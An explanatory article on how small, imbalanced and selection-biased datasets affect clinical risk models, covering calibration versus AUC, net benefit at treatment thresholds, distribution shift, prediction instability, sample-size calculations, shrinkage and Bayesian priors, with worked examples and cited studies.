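# How small, imbalanced and selection-biased datasets affect predictive models: noise, distribution shift and calibration

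## Predicted probabilities and three ways a dataset can fall short

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases with known outcomes, that takes the recorded features of a new case and returns a probability. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, and lenders use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. The fitting method can be as simple as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, or as flexible as a deep neural network. The past cases are the training sample, and the cases the model will be used on are the target population. How much people can trust the probabilities depends on how well the sample represents that population. A sample may be too small, it may contain very few cases with the outcome of interest, or it may come from an unrepresentative part of the population. These faults can occur together, but they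 produce different errors and require different corrections.

In an invented example, a disease has a prevalence of 2%, meaning that 2% of people have it. Of 10,000 people, 9,000 lack a certain blood marker, and 90 of them are sick. The other 1,000 have the marker, and 110 of them are sick. A correct model that uses only the marker predicts a risk of 1% for people without it and 11% for people with it.

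### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks sick people above healthy ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick person has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. If two sick people have predicted risks of 30% and 5%, and three healthy people have 10%, 2% and 1%, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The marker model has an AUC of only 0.73 because almost half of the sick people lack the marker.

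A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) define this as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p, where f(X) is the prediction and Y = 1 means the outcome occurs. For example, 11% of the people given an 11% probability of being sick should be sick.

A model can satisfy either requirement without the other. Doubling every risk in the example, to 2% and 22%, keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged, but both probabilities are wrong. A model that gave 3% to every sick person and 2% to every healthy one would rank them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but be badly miscalibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a model for ovarian cancer.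 Dividing all its risks by 100 would not change the AUC, but even women at extreme risk would fall below any sensible threshold for surgery. Conversely, a model that gives everyone 2% is perfectly calibrated but does not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

Two numbers describe the commonest forms of miscalibration. Both come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions, ln(p/(1 − p)):

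log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is the value of a estimated with b fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means that predicted risks are too high overall. The doubled model has an intercept of −0.77 and a slope close to 1. A model that gives 0.1% and 19% has an intercept of almost 0, because it predicts 199 cases where there are 200, but its slope is 0.46.

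The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. A prediction of 11% contributes 0.89², or 0.79, for a person who turns out sick and 0.11², or 0.01, for a healthy person. Lower is better, and the score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It also depends on prevalence. Predicting the prevalence for everyone gives a score of 0.25 when half the population is sick and 0.0196 when 2% is, so a small Brier score for a rare disease doesn't by itself show that a model predicts well. The scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to that baseline, removes much of this dependence on prevalence. It is about 0.05 for the correct marker model.

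The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, weighting each bin by its size. For the doubled model, the gaps are 1 percentage point for 90% of people and 11 points for 10%, so the ECE is 2 points, or 0.02. The result depends on the choice of bins and is biased in small test sets.

| Model | Risk without marker | Risk with marker | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Brier score | ECE |
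|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 11% | 0.73 | 0 | 1 | 0.0187 | 0 |
| Doubled | 2% | 22% | 0.73 | −0.77 | 0.95 | 0.0200 | 0.020 |
| Too extreme | 0.1% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.0194 | 0.016 |
| Same risk for all | 2% | 2% | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | 0.0196 | 0 |

By the Brier score, the doubled model is worse than giving everyone 2%, although it ranks people far better.

The same separation occurs in real models. When researchers applied the ovarian cancer model to 894 new patients, it had an AUC of 0.91 and a slope of 0.93, but its intercept was 0.81, so there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A model can also have a good intercept and slope but predict the wrong risks in the middle of its range. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish four levels of calibration in *Calibration*. Mean calibration requires the right average risk, and weak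 calibration requires a good intercept and slope. Moderate calibration requires the right frequency of events at every predicted risk. Strong calibration, which they regard as utopian, requires the right risk for every combination of features.

### Decisions at a risk threshold

Calibration matters most when people act on the predicted probability itself. A doctor who operates on every patient with a predicted risk above 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In general, choosing a threshold t implies that a needless treatment does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as a needed one does good. This reasoning works only if about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually need the operation.

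Suppose the threshold for treating the invented disease is 15%. The correct model puts nobody above it. The doubled model puts all 1,000 marker carriers above it, so doctors treat 890 healthy people and 110 sick ones. That is about eight healthy people for each sick one, more than the limit of just under six that a 15% threshold implies. Net benefit, a standard measure of whether a model improves decisions, is the share of all people who are true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives, where t is the threshold. For the doubled model it is 0.011 − 0.176 × 0.089, or about −0.005, compared with zero for treating nobody, so the model does more harm than good even though its AUC is the same as the correct model's.

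The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues gives a well-known example from a validation of two British heart-risk models in 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% risk threshold then in use, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore have led to overtreatment.

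The same problem recently arose across the United States, where the older heart-risk calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, overestimates present-day risk by 40% to 80%, according to studies cited in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026). In 50,123 primary care patients, *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found a mean ten-year risk of 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with their replacement, PREVENT. A threshold chosen for one set of probabilities does not carry over to another. Earlier studies projected that using PREVENT with the existing 7.5% threshold would make about 14.3 million adults ineligible for statins, which lower cholesterol. The March 2026 guideline also changed the thresholds and other criteria, and Spitz and colleagues estimate that it raises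 eligibility from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults aged 30 to 79.

Researchers nevertheless check calibration much less often than discrimination. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI studies of chronic kidney disease, found that only 12 of 169 studies assessed calibration. In kidney transplantation, *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* found that 70 of 156 model reports assessed it, and 11 of those 70 gave a calibration slope or intercept.

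### Too few, too rare, wrongly chosen

Suppose a health system serves a million people, 20,000 of whom have the invented disease, and wants a model for all million people.

If it draws 500 records at random, it will have about 10 sick patients. Chance alone will usually put the number between 4 and 16, so the sample may suggest a prevalence anywhere from 0.8% to 3.2%. This random error is the problem with a small sample, and it shrinks as records are added. With 50,000 random records, a hundred times as many, the error falls to a tenth and the range narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%. The prevalence estimate can be too high or too low, but a flexible model fitted to few records also errs in a predictable direction. It fits chance patterns in the sample, which makes its predicted risks too extreme.

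The 50,000 random records contain about 1,000 sick patients and 49,000 healthy ones. This large difference in the number of examples per class is called class imbalance, and here it matches the population. If the health system discarded healthy records until the classes were equal, the sample would put the prevalence at 50% instead of 2%. Imbalance makes some summaries, such as accuracy, useless, since labelling everyone healthy is correct 98% of the time. Several researchers have argued that it makes the AUC misleading too. Van Calster and colleagues reject this in the 2024 overview because the AUC measures ranking and was never meant to reflect how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to alarm a healthy one. The number of sick patients limits what a model can learn about them, so at the same ratio of 49 to 1, a dataset with a thousand may have plenty while one with ten has very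 few.

Selection bias arises when the way cases or labels enter the data makes them differ systematically from the target population. Suppose doctors test 50,000 of the million people, choosing the patients who worry them, and find 6,000 sick. The dataset is as large as before and less imbalanced, but prevalence is 12% in the dataset and about 1.5% among the 950,000 untested people. Ten times as many records from the same doctors would only make the 12% estimate more precise.

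If S = 1 marks the patients whom doctors tested, the model learns P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), while the health system needs P(Y = 1 | X). The two are equal if testing depends only on the features X that the model receives. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) writes this condition as P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). Doctors also respond to a patient's pallor or manner, and the condition fails if the records omit these. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) points out that the data alone are compatible with every untested patient being sick or with none being sick, so the tested patients' records can't show how badly the condition fails.

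Selection can distort how a model ranks patients as well as its average prediction. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) of patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation. Among such patients, the models predicted the need to reopen or bypass an artery with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUCs for serious cardiac events within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. The outcomes differ because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of selection. But the AUC among the untested still fell to 0.38 in a simulation that used the same outcome for both groups and exact risks for the tested, which ruled out sampling error. This happens because doctors test a patient with a normal ECG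 only when something else is alarming, so a normal ECG can accompany disease among the tested.

### Noise and distribution shift

These faults also affect how well a model handles two other problems. The first is noise, meaning errors in the data. Label noise is error in the recorded outcomes, such as a sick patient coded as healthy. Inputs can also be wrong, as when laboratory kits give different readings for the same blood. Miscoding one sick patient corrupts a tenth of the evidence about the disease if the sample includes 10 sick people, but only a thousandth if it includes 1,000.

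The other problem is distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Selection bias creates a shift from the start, but even a model trained on a perfect random sample can be affected later, when it is used at another hospital or medical practice changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three kinds of shift, using p for the training distribution and q for the new one.

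- Input shift, or covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The mix of patients changes, and the risk of each type of patient does not.
- Prevalence shift, also known as label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). The disease becomes more or less common, while the sick look as they did before, and so do the healthy.
- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). The same patients now have different risks.

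The first two are easy to confuse because both can change the share of people who are sick. Suppose the prevalence of the invented disease rises from 2% to 4%. If it rises because 30% of people now carry the marker instead of 10%, the risks of 1% and 11% remain correct and the model needs no change. If instead the disease has spread, but the marker is as common as before among the sick and among the healthy, every patient's odds grow by the same factor and the correct risks become 2% and 20%. Repairing a model therefore requires knowing why the prevalence changed as well as its new value.

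Treatment is a common cause of concept shift. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) compared the two American heart-risk calculators in 193,885 Californians followed for ten years. The calculators ranked patients about equally well, with C statistics (the equivalent of the AUC) of 0.723 for PREVENT and 0.725 for the older equations. Among patients to whom each calculator gave a risk of at least 10%, PREVENT predicted 12.0% on average and 11.6% had an event, while the older equations predicted 16.8% and 8.0% had one. Among patients who took no statins and had predicted risks between 7.5% and 10%, both calculators predicted 8.6% on average, but 13.5% of PREVENT's group and 8.3% of the older equations' group had an event. Part of this reversal may be an artefact, since a patient who had a heart attack early had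 less time to start a statin and so was more likely to count as untreated. Even so, calibration depends on the population as well as the model, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% faces uncertainty even if the figure is exact, because nobody knows whether that patient will be among the 30 in 100 who have the outcome. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the outcome given the available features. The figure may also be wrong because the model learned from limited data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with two models of death after a heart attack, one fitted to 40,830 patients and the other to 500 of them.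 The smaller model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Such uncertainty can change a decision. For a man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a risk of 5% or more, the fitted equation gave 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in its coefficients gave 4.7%.

Both parts of the usual rule, that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, need qualification. Measuring another feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. For example, a scan might divide the marker carriers, all at 11%, into people at 2% and people at 60%. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that two terms cannot cover all the quantities that researchers use them to describe.

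The other half of the rule fails when the data come from the wrong place. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. Every training case has the input X = 0, where the labels are coin flips. At X = 1, a single hidden bit fixes the label. The uncertainty at X = 1 is epistemic, because someone who knew the bit could predict the label with certainty. No number of records at X = 0 reduces this uncertainty, but one labelled case at X = 1 removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

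The error from using only 500 random records is of the first kind. The unknown risk of patients whom doctors never test is of the second kind. Another million records from the usual testing would leave that risk unknown, but the health system could estimate it by testing a random sample of those patients.

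## Small samples: unstable predictions and overconfidence

A random sample of 500 people from the population in the invented example will include about 50 who carry the blood marker. On average 5.5 of the 50 will be sick, but chance could easily make it 2 or 10, and the model would then give carriers a risk of 4% or 20% instead of 11%. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, whether a carrier is treated depends on which 500 people were sampled.

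Statisticians call this dependence on the sample drawn instability. It can push a patient's predicted risk up or down. Small samples also cause overconfidence, a systematic error in which predicted risks tend to be too extreme, especially when a model has many features relative to its records. A correction that makes all the risks less extreme can remove overconfidence on average but still leave each patient's predicted risk heavily dependent on the sample.

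### Instability from one sample to the next

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) measured instability in an artificial population where half the people have the outcome. One feature determines a person's risk, and ten others are noise. They drew 1,000 samples of the same size and fitted a logistic regression to each, using a lasso penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. They applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people and compared the predictions at four levels.

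1. **The mean predicted risk.** With 100 records per sample, 95% of the models put the mean between 42% and 58%. With 5,000 records, they put it between 49% and 51%.
2. **The distribution of predicted risks.** In small samples its shape varies from model to model, and so does the calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against predicted risks.
3. **The mean risk in a subgroup.** Among people with low values of the real feature, models from 100 records gave averages that ranged mainly from 10% to 30%.
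4. **The risk of an individual.** One person with a true risk of about 50% received predictions from 14% to 85% when the samples had 100 records.

With 385 records, the number needed to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, calibration curves became fairly stable, but predictions for individuals still varied widely. Even with 5,000 records, an individual's estimated risk of 50% could be off by about 10 points.

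Real medical records show a similar pattern. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, treated the records of nearly 1.9 million British women as a complete population and fitted a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk to them. They then refitted the model, with the same nine features, to 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes, and used every version to predict the risks of the same 387,557 women from a more recent period. For each woman and sample size, they measured the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 1,000 predictions.

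| Records per sample | Median range for women at 9–10% risk | Patients at 14–15% risk placed below 10% | Median C statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.6 points | under 0.01% | 0.868 |
| 50,000 | 2.3 points | 0.01% | 0.868 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 points | 2.5% | 0.867 |
| 2,954 | 9.6 points | 16.2% | 0.863 |
| 1,434 | 14.4 points | 26.9% | 0.857 |

The smallest sample size, 1,434, is the minimum for this model under a published formula. At that size, the range of a woman's predictions is wider than her risk. The range shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving the range takes about four times as many records.

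A researcher who looked only at the C statistic would notice little of this variation. Picking the models that rank patients best doesn't reduce it much. With 10,000 records, the range of predicted risks for women at 9–10% risk was 5.2 percentage points across all models and 4.3 points across the third of models with the highest C statistics.

Models in routine use are based on very different amounts of data. According to Pate and colleagues, the British calculator QRISK3 used records from almost 8 million people. The American Pooled Cohort Equations used data from 11,240 white men and 1,647 African American men. The ranges found in British women don't carry over exactly to other features and patients, but they suggest that the American calculator's risks are much less stable for African American men than for white men.

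This instability has worse consequences for individuals than for the population. At the British treatment threshold of 10%, the model fitted to all the women had a net benefit of 0.022. The middle 95% of models fitted to 1,434 records had net benefits from 0.017 to 0.021. The population would therefore keep most of the benefit even with an unstable model, although it could lose almost a quarter with an unlucky sample. But more than a quarter of the women with a risk of 14% to 15% would fall below the threshold and miss out on treatment. Instability changes fewer decisions far from the threshold, since a patient whose predictions range from 30% to 60% is above 10% in any case.

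Flexible models such as neural networks add another source of instability, because their training uses random starting values and a random order of examples. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated this randomness from the effect of the data in a simulation with five features, training each type of model 100 times on 500 records. For people with true risks between 40% and 50%, predictions from models trained on different samples had a 95% range of 26 percentage points for logistic regression, 39 for a small neural network and 49 for a larger one, although all three models were about 73% accurate.

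When Miller and Blume kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, the two networks' predictions still ranged over 11 and 14 points. They describe this as comparable to the effect of new data, but that is too strong for samples of 500, where changing the seed produced less than a third of the range that new data did. The variation is still troubling, since neither the patient nor the evidence has changed. With 5,000 records, the ranges from new data fell to 8 points for logistic regression and to 13 and 15 points for the networks.

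### Checking stability with the bootstrap

A researcher normally has only one sample, but the bootstrap simulates new ones by resampling from it. Riley and Collins recommend the following procedure for a model developed from N people.

1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of each of the N people.
2. Draw N people at random from the same data, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
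3. Build a new model from the redrawn data by repeating the whole original procedure, including any selection of features and tuning of settings.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of everyone in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.
6. Store each person's original prediction together with the predictions from all the bootstrap models.
7. Plot the spread of predictions and calibration curves, and calculate how far the bootstrap predictions lie from the original ones.

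The usual summary for person i is the mean absolute prediction error,

MAPE(i) = (1/B) × Σ |p̂(b,i) − p̂(i)|,

where B is the number of bootstrap models, p̂(i) is the original prediction and p̂(b,i) is the prediction from bootstrap model b. Averaging over people gives one figure for the model, though an average can hide severe instability among patients at high risk.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to get wrong. A bootstrap sample smaller than N would exaggerate the instability. Keeping the originally selected features would understate it, because a different sample might have led the researcher to select different ones.

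Riley and Collins applied the procedure to the data on deaths after a heart attack. With all 40,830 patients, the bootstrap predictions differed from the original ones by an average of 0.3 percentage points. With 300 patients, of whom 21 died, the average difference was 3 points, and the bootstrap predictions for a patient originally predicted to have a 50% risk ranged from about 10% to 80%.

The choice of settings also had a large effect. In a sample of 752 patients, the average difference was 1.9 points for a lasso model and 4.7 points for a random forest with the software's default settings. Limiting the forest's decision trees to three levels reduced its average difference to 1.9 points. A random forest already averages trees fitted to bootstrap samples, so averaging alone does not guarantee stable predictions.

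Some medical studies use much smaller samples. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* describes a model that uses three features from brain scans to predict whether a drug will work. It was built from 49 patients with a hormone disorder, and the researchers had compared 11 types of classifier. In 1,000 bootstrap repetitions, predictions differed from the original ones by an average of 17.6 points. On average, 26.3% of the bootstrap models put a patient in the opposite class from the published model, and for 6 of the 49 patients, most of the bootstrap models did so. The selection procedure chose the first of the three features again in only about half the repetitions, and the other two in 27% and 16%.

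The bootstrap shows how much models vary around the original model, which may itself be far from the truth. If doctors chose the patients in an unrepresentative way, every bootstrap sample has the same selection bias, and hundreds of models can predict nearly the same wrong risk.

### Why small samples make predictions too extreme

A model trained on a small sample fits chance patterns, which make its predicted risks more spread out. These patterns do not recur in new patients, so the true risks are closer together than the predictions.

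Overconfidence is most obvious when there are more features than records. A logistic regression can then usually separate the sick from the healthy perfectly in the training sample, and its fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow, which drives every prediction towards 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues prove that overconfidence also occurs when the model is correct and the records far outnumber the features, although perfect separation has led many researchers to attribute it to models with too many parameters.

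Their theorem concerns n records with d features each, under these assumptions:

- The features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution.
- The true risk follows a logistic model, P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x), where w is the vector of true coefficients and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability.
- The analyst fits this same model by maximum likelihood, with no penalty on the coefficients.
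- Both n and d grow without limit, while d/n approaches a small constant and the length of w stays the same.

Under these conditions, for any predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1,

p − P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) ≈ C(p) × d/n, with C(p) > 0.

For predictions above 0.5, the observed frequency is therefore lower than the prediction. The error is symmetric, so below 0.5 the observed frequency is higher. Doubling the number of records per feature roughly halves the gap on either side but never reverses its direction.

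The reason is geometric. Call the fitted coefficient vector ŵ, and let θ be the angle between it and w. There is only one direction along w, but there are d − 1 directions at right angles to it, so most of the estimation error lies at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, such error makes ŵ longer than w. It also turns ŵ away from w. If a group of people all have predicted log-odds L, their true log-odds are

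(‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × L + ‖w‖ × sin θ × Z,

where ‖w‖ and ‖ŵ‖ are the lengths of the vectors and Z is a standard normal variable, which differs from person to person and represents what the fitted direction misses.

Lengthening and turning both make the multiplier of L less than 1, so the true log-odds are on average closer to zero than the predicted ones. The term with Z averages zero on the log-odds scale, but it still affects the average probability. Above 50% the logistic curve flattens as it rises, so a person whose log-odds are above the group's average gains less probability than a person equally far below it loses. This moves the group's average risk a little further towards 50%.

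Suppose the true vector has length 1 and there are 20 records per feature. To a first approximation, the theory implies that the fitted vector is about 16% too long and points about 25 degrees away from the true one. A predicted risk of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. Multiplying by cos 25° and dividing by 1.16 gives log-odds of 1.08, or a risk of 75%, and averaging over Z lowers this to about 74%. About 74% of people given a risk of 80% would therefore have the outcome, even though the analyst used the right model and had 20 records per feature.

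Simulations by Bai and colleagues with 100 features agree closely with the theory. Logistic regression was overconfident at every ratio they tried, from 4 to 100 records per feature, and most overconfident at 4. To test whether the result depends on normally distributed features, they fitted a multi-class logistic regression to 25,000 photographs with 3,072 features each. This model was also overconfident, with both the real labels and artificial labels drawn from a logistic model.

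Classical statistical theory, by contrast, holds d fixed while n grows. The calibration error at a given p then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. This is compatible with consistent overconfidence, because larger random errors can mask a small consistent one. With 5 features and 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01 and d/n is only 0.0005, so random error dominates. With 500 features and the same number of records, d/n is 0.05 and the overconfidence is easy to see. The constants also matter, but this is why the classical approximation can mislead when a dataset has hundreds of features.

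Not every model is overconfident. When Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with another S-shaped curve, predictions were slightly underconfident, but only between 50% and about 51%. More importantly, their theorem doesn't cover models fitted with a penalty, which many analysts use to make predictions less extreme.

### How many records are enough

For decades, the usual advice was to have at least 10 events (people with the outcome) for every candidate coefficient. Riley, Ensor and colleagues argue in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that no single ratio can suit every problem, because the ratio needed depends on the total number of people, how common the outcome is and how well the features predict it. The number of coefficients has to include every one the researchers tried, since discarding the weak ones after looking at the data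 doesn't undo the overfitting.

For a yes-or-no outcome, they propose four calculations and recommend the largest of the four answers.

1. **Estimate the overall risk precisely.** A margin of error of 5 points takes 385 people if the prevalence is 50% and 139 if it is 10%.
2. **Keep the average error of individual predictions small.** With 10 coefficients and a prevalence of 30%, an average error of 5 points takes 461 people.
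3. **Limit overfitting.** The sample should be large enough that the coefficients need to shrink by no more than 10%.
4. **Limit optimism.** The model should explain almost as much of the variation in new patients as it appears to explain in its own training data.

The third calculation uses the formula

n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)],

where P is the number of candidate coefficients, S is the target shrinkage factor, usually 0.9, and R² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much the model explains. With 20 coefficients and an R² of 0.1, the answer is 1,698 people. At a prevalence of 30%, this means 25.5 events per coefficient, well above the old rule.

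The formula makes the number of records, n, proportional to the number of coefficients, P, so it fixes the number of records per coefficient. Overconfidence depends on the same ratio in the theorem of Bai and colleagues. A weaker signal, meaning a lower R², requires more records. The maximum possible R² is low for rare outcomes, at 0.11 for a prevalence of 1% compared with 0.75 for 50%.

The first calculation can give too small a sample when the outcome is rare. At the invented disease's 2% prevalence, a margin of 5 points requires only 31 people, and on average fewer than one of them would be sick. A researcher would need a much narrower margin for a useful estimate, and the number of sick people matters more than the number of records.

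Individual predictions can also be unstable in samples that meet these criteria, as the 14.4-point range at the minimum size in the British study shows. Riley and Collins explain that the minimum size is meant to keep the mean and distribution of risks stable, but not necessarily the predictions for subgroups or individuals.

A newer approach lets researchers choose what should be stable and test it in advance. In *A general sample size framework*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025) ask the researcher to specify a reference model, a plausible guess at the true relation between the features and the outcome. A computer uses this model to generate an artificial population of at least 100,000 people whose true risks are known. It then draws a development sample of the proposed size, fits the planned type of model and measures its performance in the whole population. Repeating these last steps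 at least 1,000 times shows the average performance and how often a single sample would lead to a bad model.

Their example concerns complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. The model has 10 coefficients for nine features, and 68% of the women have a complication. The earlier formula gives a minimum sample of 456 women for ordinary logistic regression. The researchers compared samples of 456 and 75 women for several methods. Ridge regression, which appears in the table, shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero.

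| Method | Mean slope, 75 women | 95% range of slopes, 75 women | Mean slope, 456 women | Chance of a slope from 0.85 to 1.15, 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.89 | 57% |
| Lasso | 0.94 | −0.03 to 3.23 | 1.03 | 63% |
| Ridge | 1.83 | 0.18 to 8.14 | 1.17 | 47% |
| Bayesian lasso | 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.94 | 0.89 | 60% |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.27 | 0.35 to 4.02 | 1.00 | 70% |
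| Random forest, three levels | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.42 | 1.63 | 0% |

For the unpenalised model, the mean calibration slope at 456 women was 0.89, close to the formula's target of 0.9. But a single study of that size had only a 57% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. The 95% interval for an individual woman's risk was 25 points wide on average, compared with 66 points at 75 women. Even Bayesian ridge regression, which performed best in the table at 456 women, needed about 1,000 women for a 90% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

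The random forest had a good average slope with 75 women and a poor one with 456, so more data didn't improve calibration while the settings stayed the same. A possible explanation is that trees limited to three levels cannot express strong differences in risk, which makes their predictions too moderate, while overfitting in a very small sample makes them too extreme. These errors would roughly cancel with 75 women, but with 456 the overfitting would be gone and the predictions would be too moderate.

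The answer also depends on the decision threshold. In this example, doctors treat women whose predicted risk is at least 50%, and treating every woman gives a net benefit of 0.36 because most of them have complications. The reference model reaches 0.41. The unpenalised model from 75 women averaged 0.36, no better than treating everyone. A researcher who required 80% of the reference model's benefit would still have accepted it, because it kept 88%.

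The accuracy of the simulations depends on the reference model, which a researcher must specify before collecting the data. If the features are less informative in reality than in that model, the recommended sample will be too small. Riley and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the simulations with several plausible reference models.

### Shrinkage and penalties

If predictions are too extreme, an obvious remedy is to make them less so. The simplest version multiplies every coefficient by the same shrinkage factor S:

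log-odds of the outcome = a + S × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

The analyst then adjusts the intercept, a, so that the average predicted risk remains correct. The unpenalised pre-eclampsia model from 456 women had an average slope of 0.89, so multiplying its coefficients by 0.89 would correct the overconfidence on average. Ridge and lasso instead shrink the coefficients during fitting, by adding a penalty that grows with their size. A tuning parameter sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts usually choose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

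S and the tuning parameter are estimated from the same small sample as the coefficients. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) show how uncertain these estimates can be. For a blood pressure model with seven features and 262 patients, the estimate of S was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With only 50 of the patients, it was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21, so the data could not show whether to halve the coefficients or enlarge them.

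They also simulated 500 datasets at each of ten sizes from 100 to 1,000 records, each with five real features and 15 useless ones. In the smallest datasets, the slopes of some penalised models ranged from about 0 to 5. In large samples, the slopes usually fell between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the choice of penalty made little difference. Repeating the cross-validation across bootstrap samples made the estimated penalty more stable but did not solve the problem.

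Chance is another reason shrinkage can fail when it is most needed. If a sample happens to make the features look highly predictive, the coefficients come out too large and the model also appears to need little shrinkage. Riley and colleagues point out that the estimated correction therefore tends to be too small in the samples where the apparent performance is too good.

The lasso results for 75 women with pre-eclampsia show how an average can hide variation between models. The mean calibration slope of 0.94 was close to ideal, but individual slopes ranged from near 0, where predictions were almost unrelated to risk, to above 3, where predictions were far too close together. Penalties still improve predictions on average, so a researcher with few records has good reason to use one. But the researcher cannot tell from the average which of the 1,000 models the available sample has produced.

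Shrinkage also reduces instability, but only modestly. Riley and Collins added 20 useless features to the heart attack data and took a sample of 752 patients. The lasso cut the average difference between original and bootstrap predictions from 3.8 to 2.9 points. For someone with a predicted risk of 30%, the range of bootstrap predictions narrowed from about 5–70% to about 10–60%.

*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) aims to reduce instability by building the bootstrap into the training penalty. An older method stabilises predictions by averaging them across many bootstrap models, but doctors then have many models to interpret. The new penalty is meant to produce one stable model.

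### Priors and pretrained models

All these corrections use the same few records. Bayesian methods can add outside knowledge through a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different coefficient values are before the analyst sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. The prediction for a patient is then the average of the predictions from all possible coefficient vectors, weighted by their posterior probability.

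This averaging counteracts overconfidence in a way that a single best-fitting vector does not. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, analysed it in a setting much like that of Bai and colleagues, with normally distributed features and with n and d growing together. They used a probit model, in which the normal cumulative distribution function Φ takes the place of the logistic curve. The Bayesian prediction is then approximately

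Φ( ŵ·x / √(τ² + v(x)) ),

where ŵ is here the average coefficient vector in the posterior, τ is the amount of noise in the outcomes, and v(x) is the uncertainty about this patient that comes from limited data. When data are scarce, v(x) is large and the prediction moves towards 50%. As records accumulate relative to the number of features, v(x) shrinks towards zero and the correction disappears.

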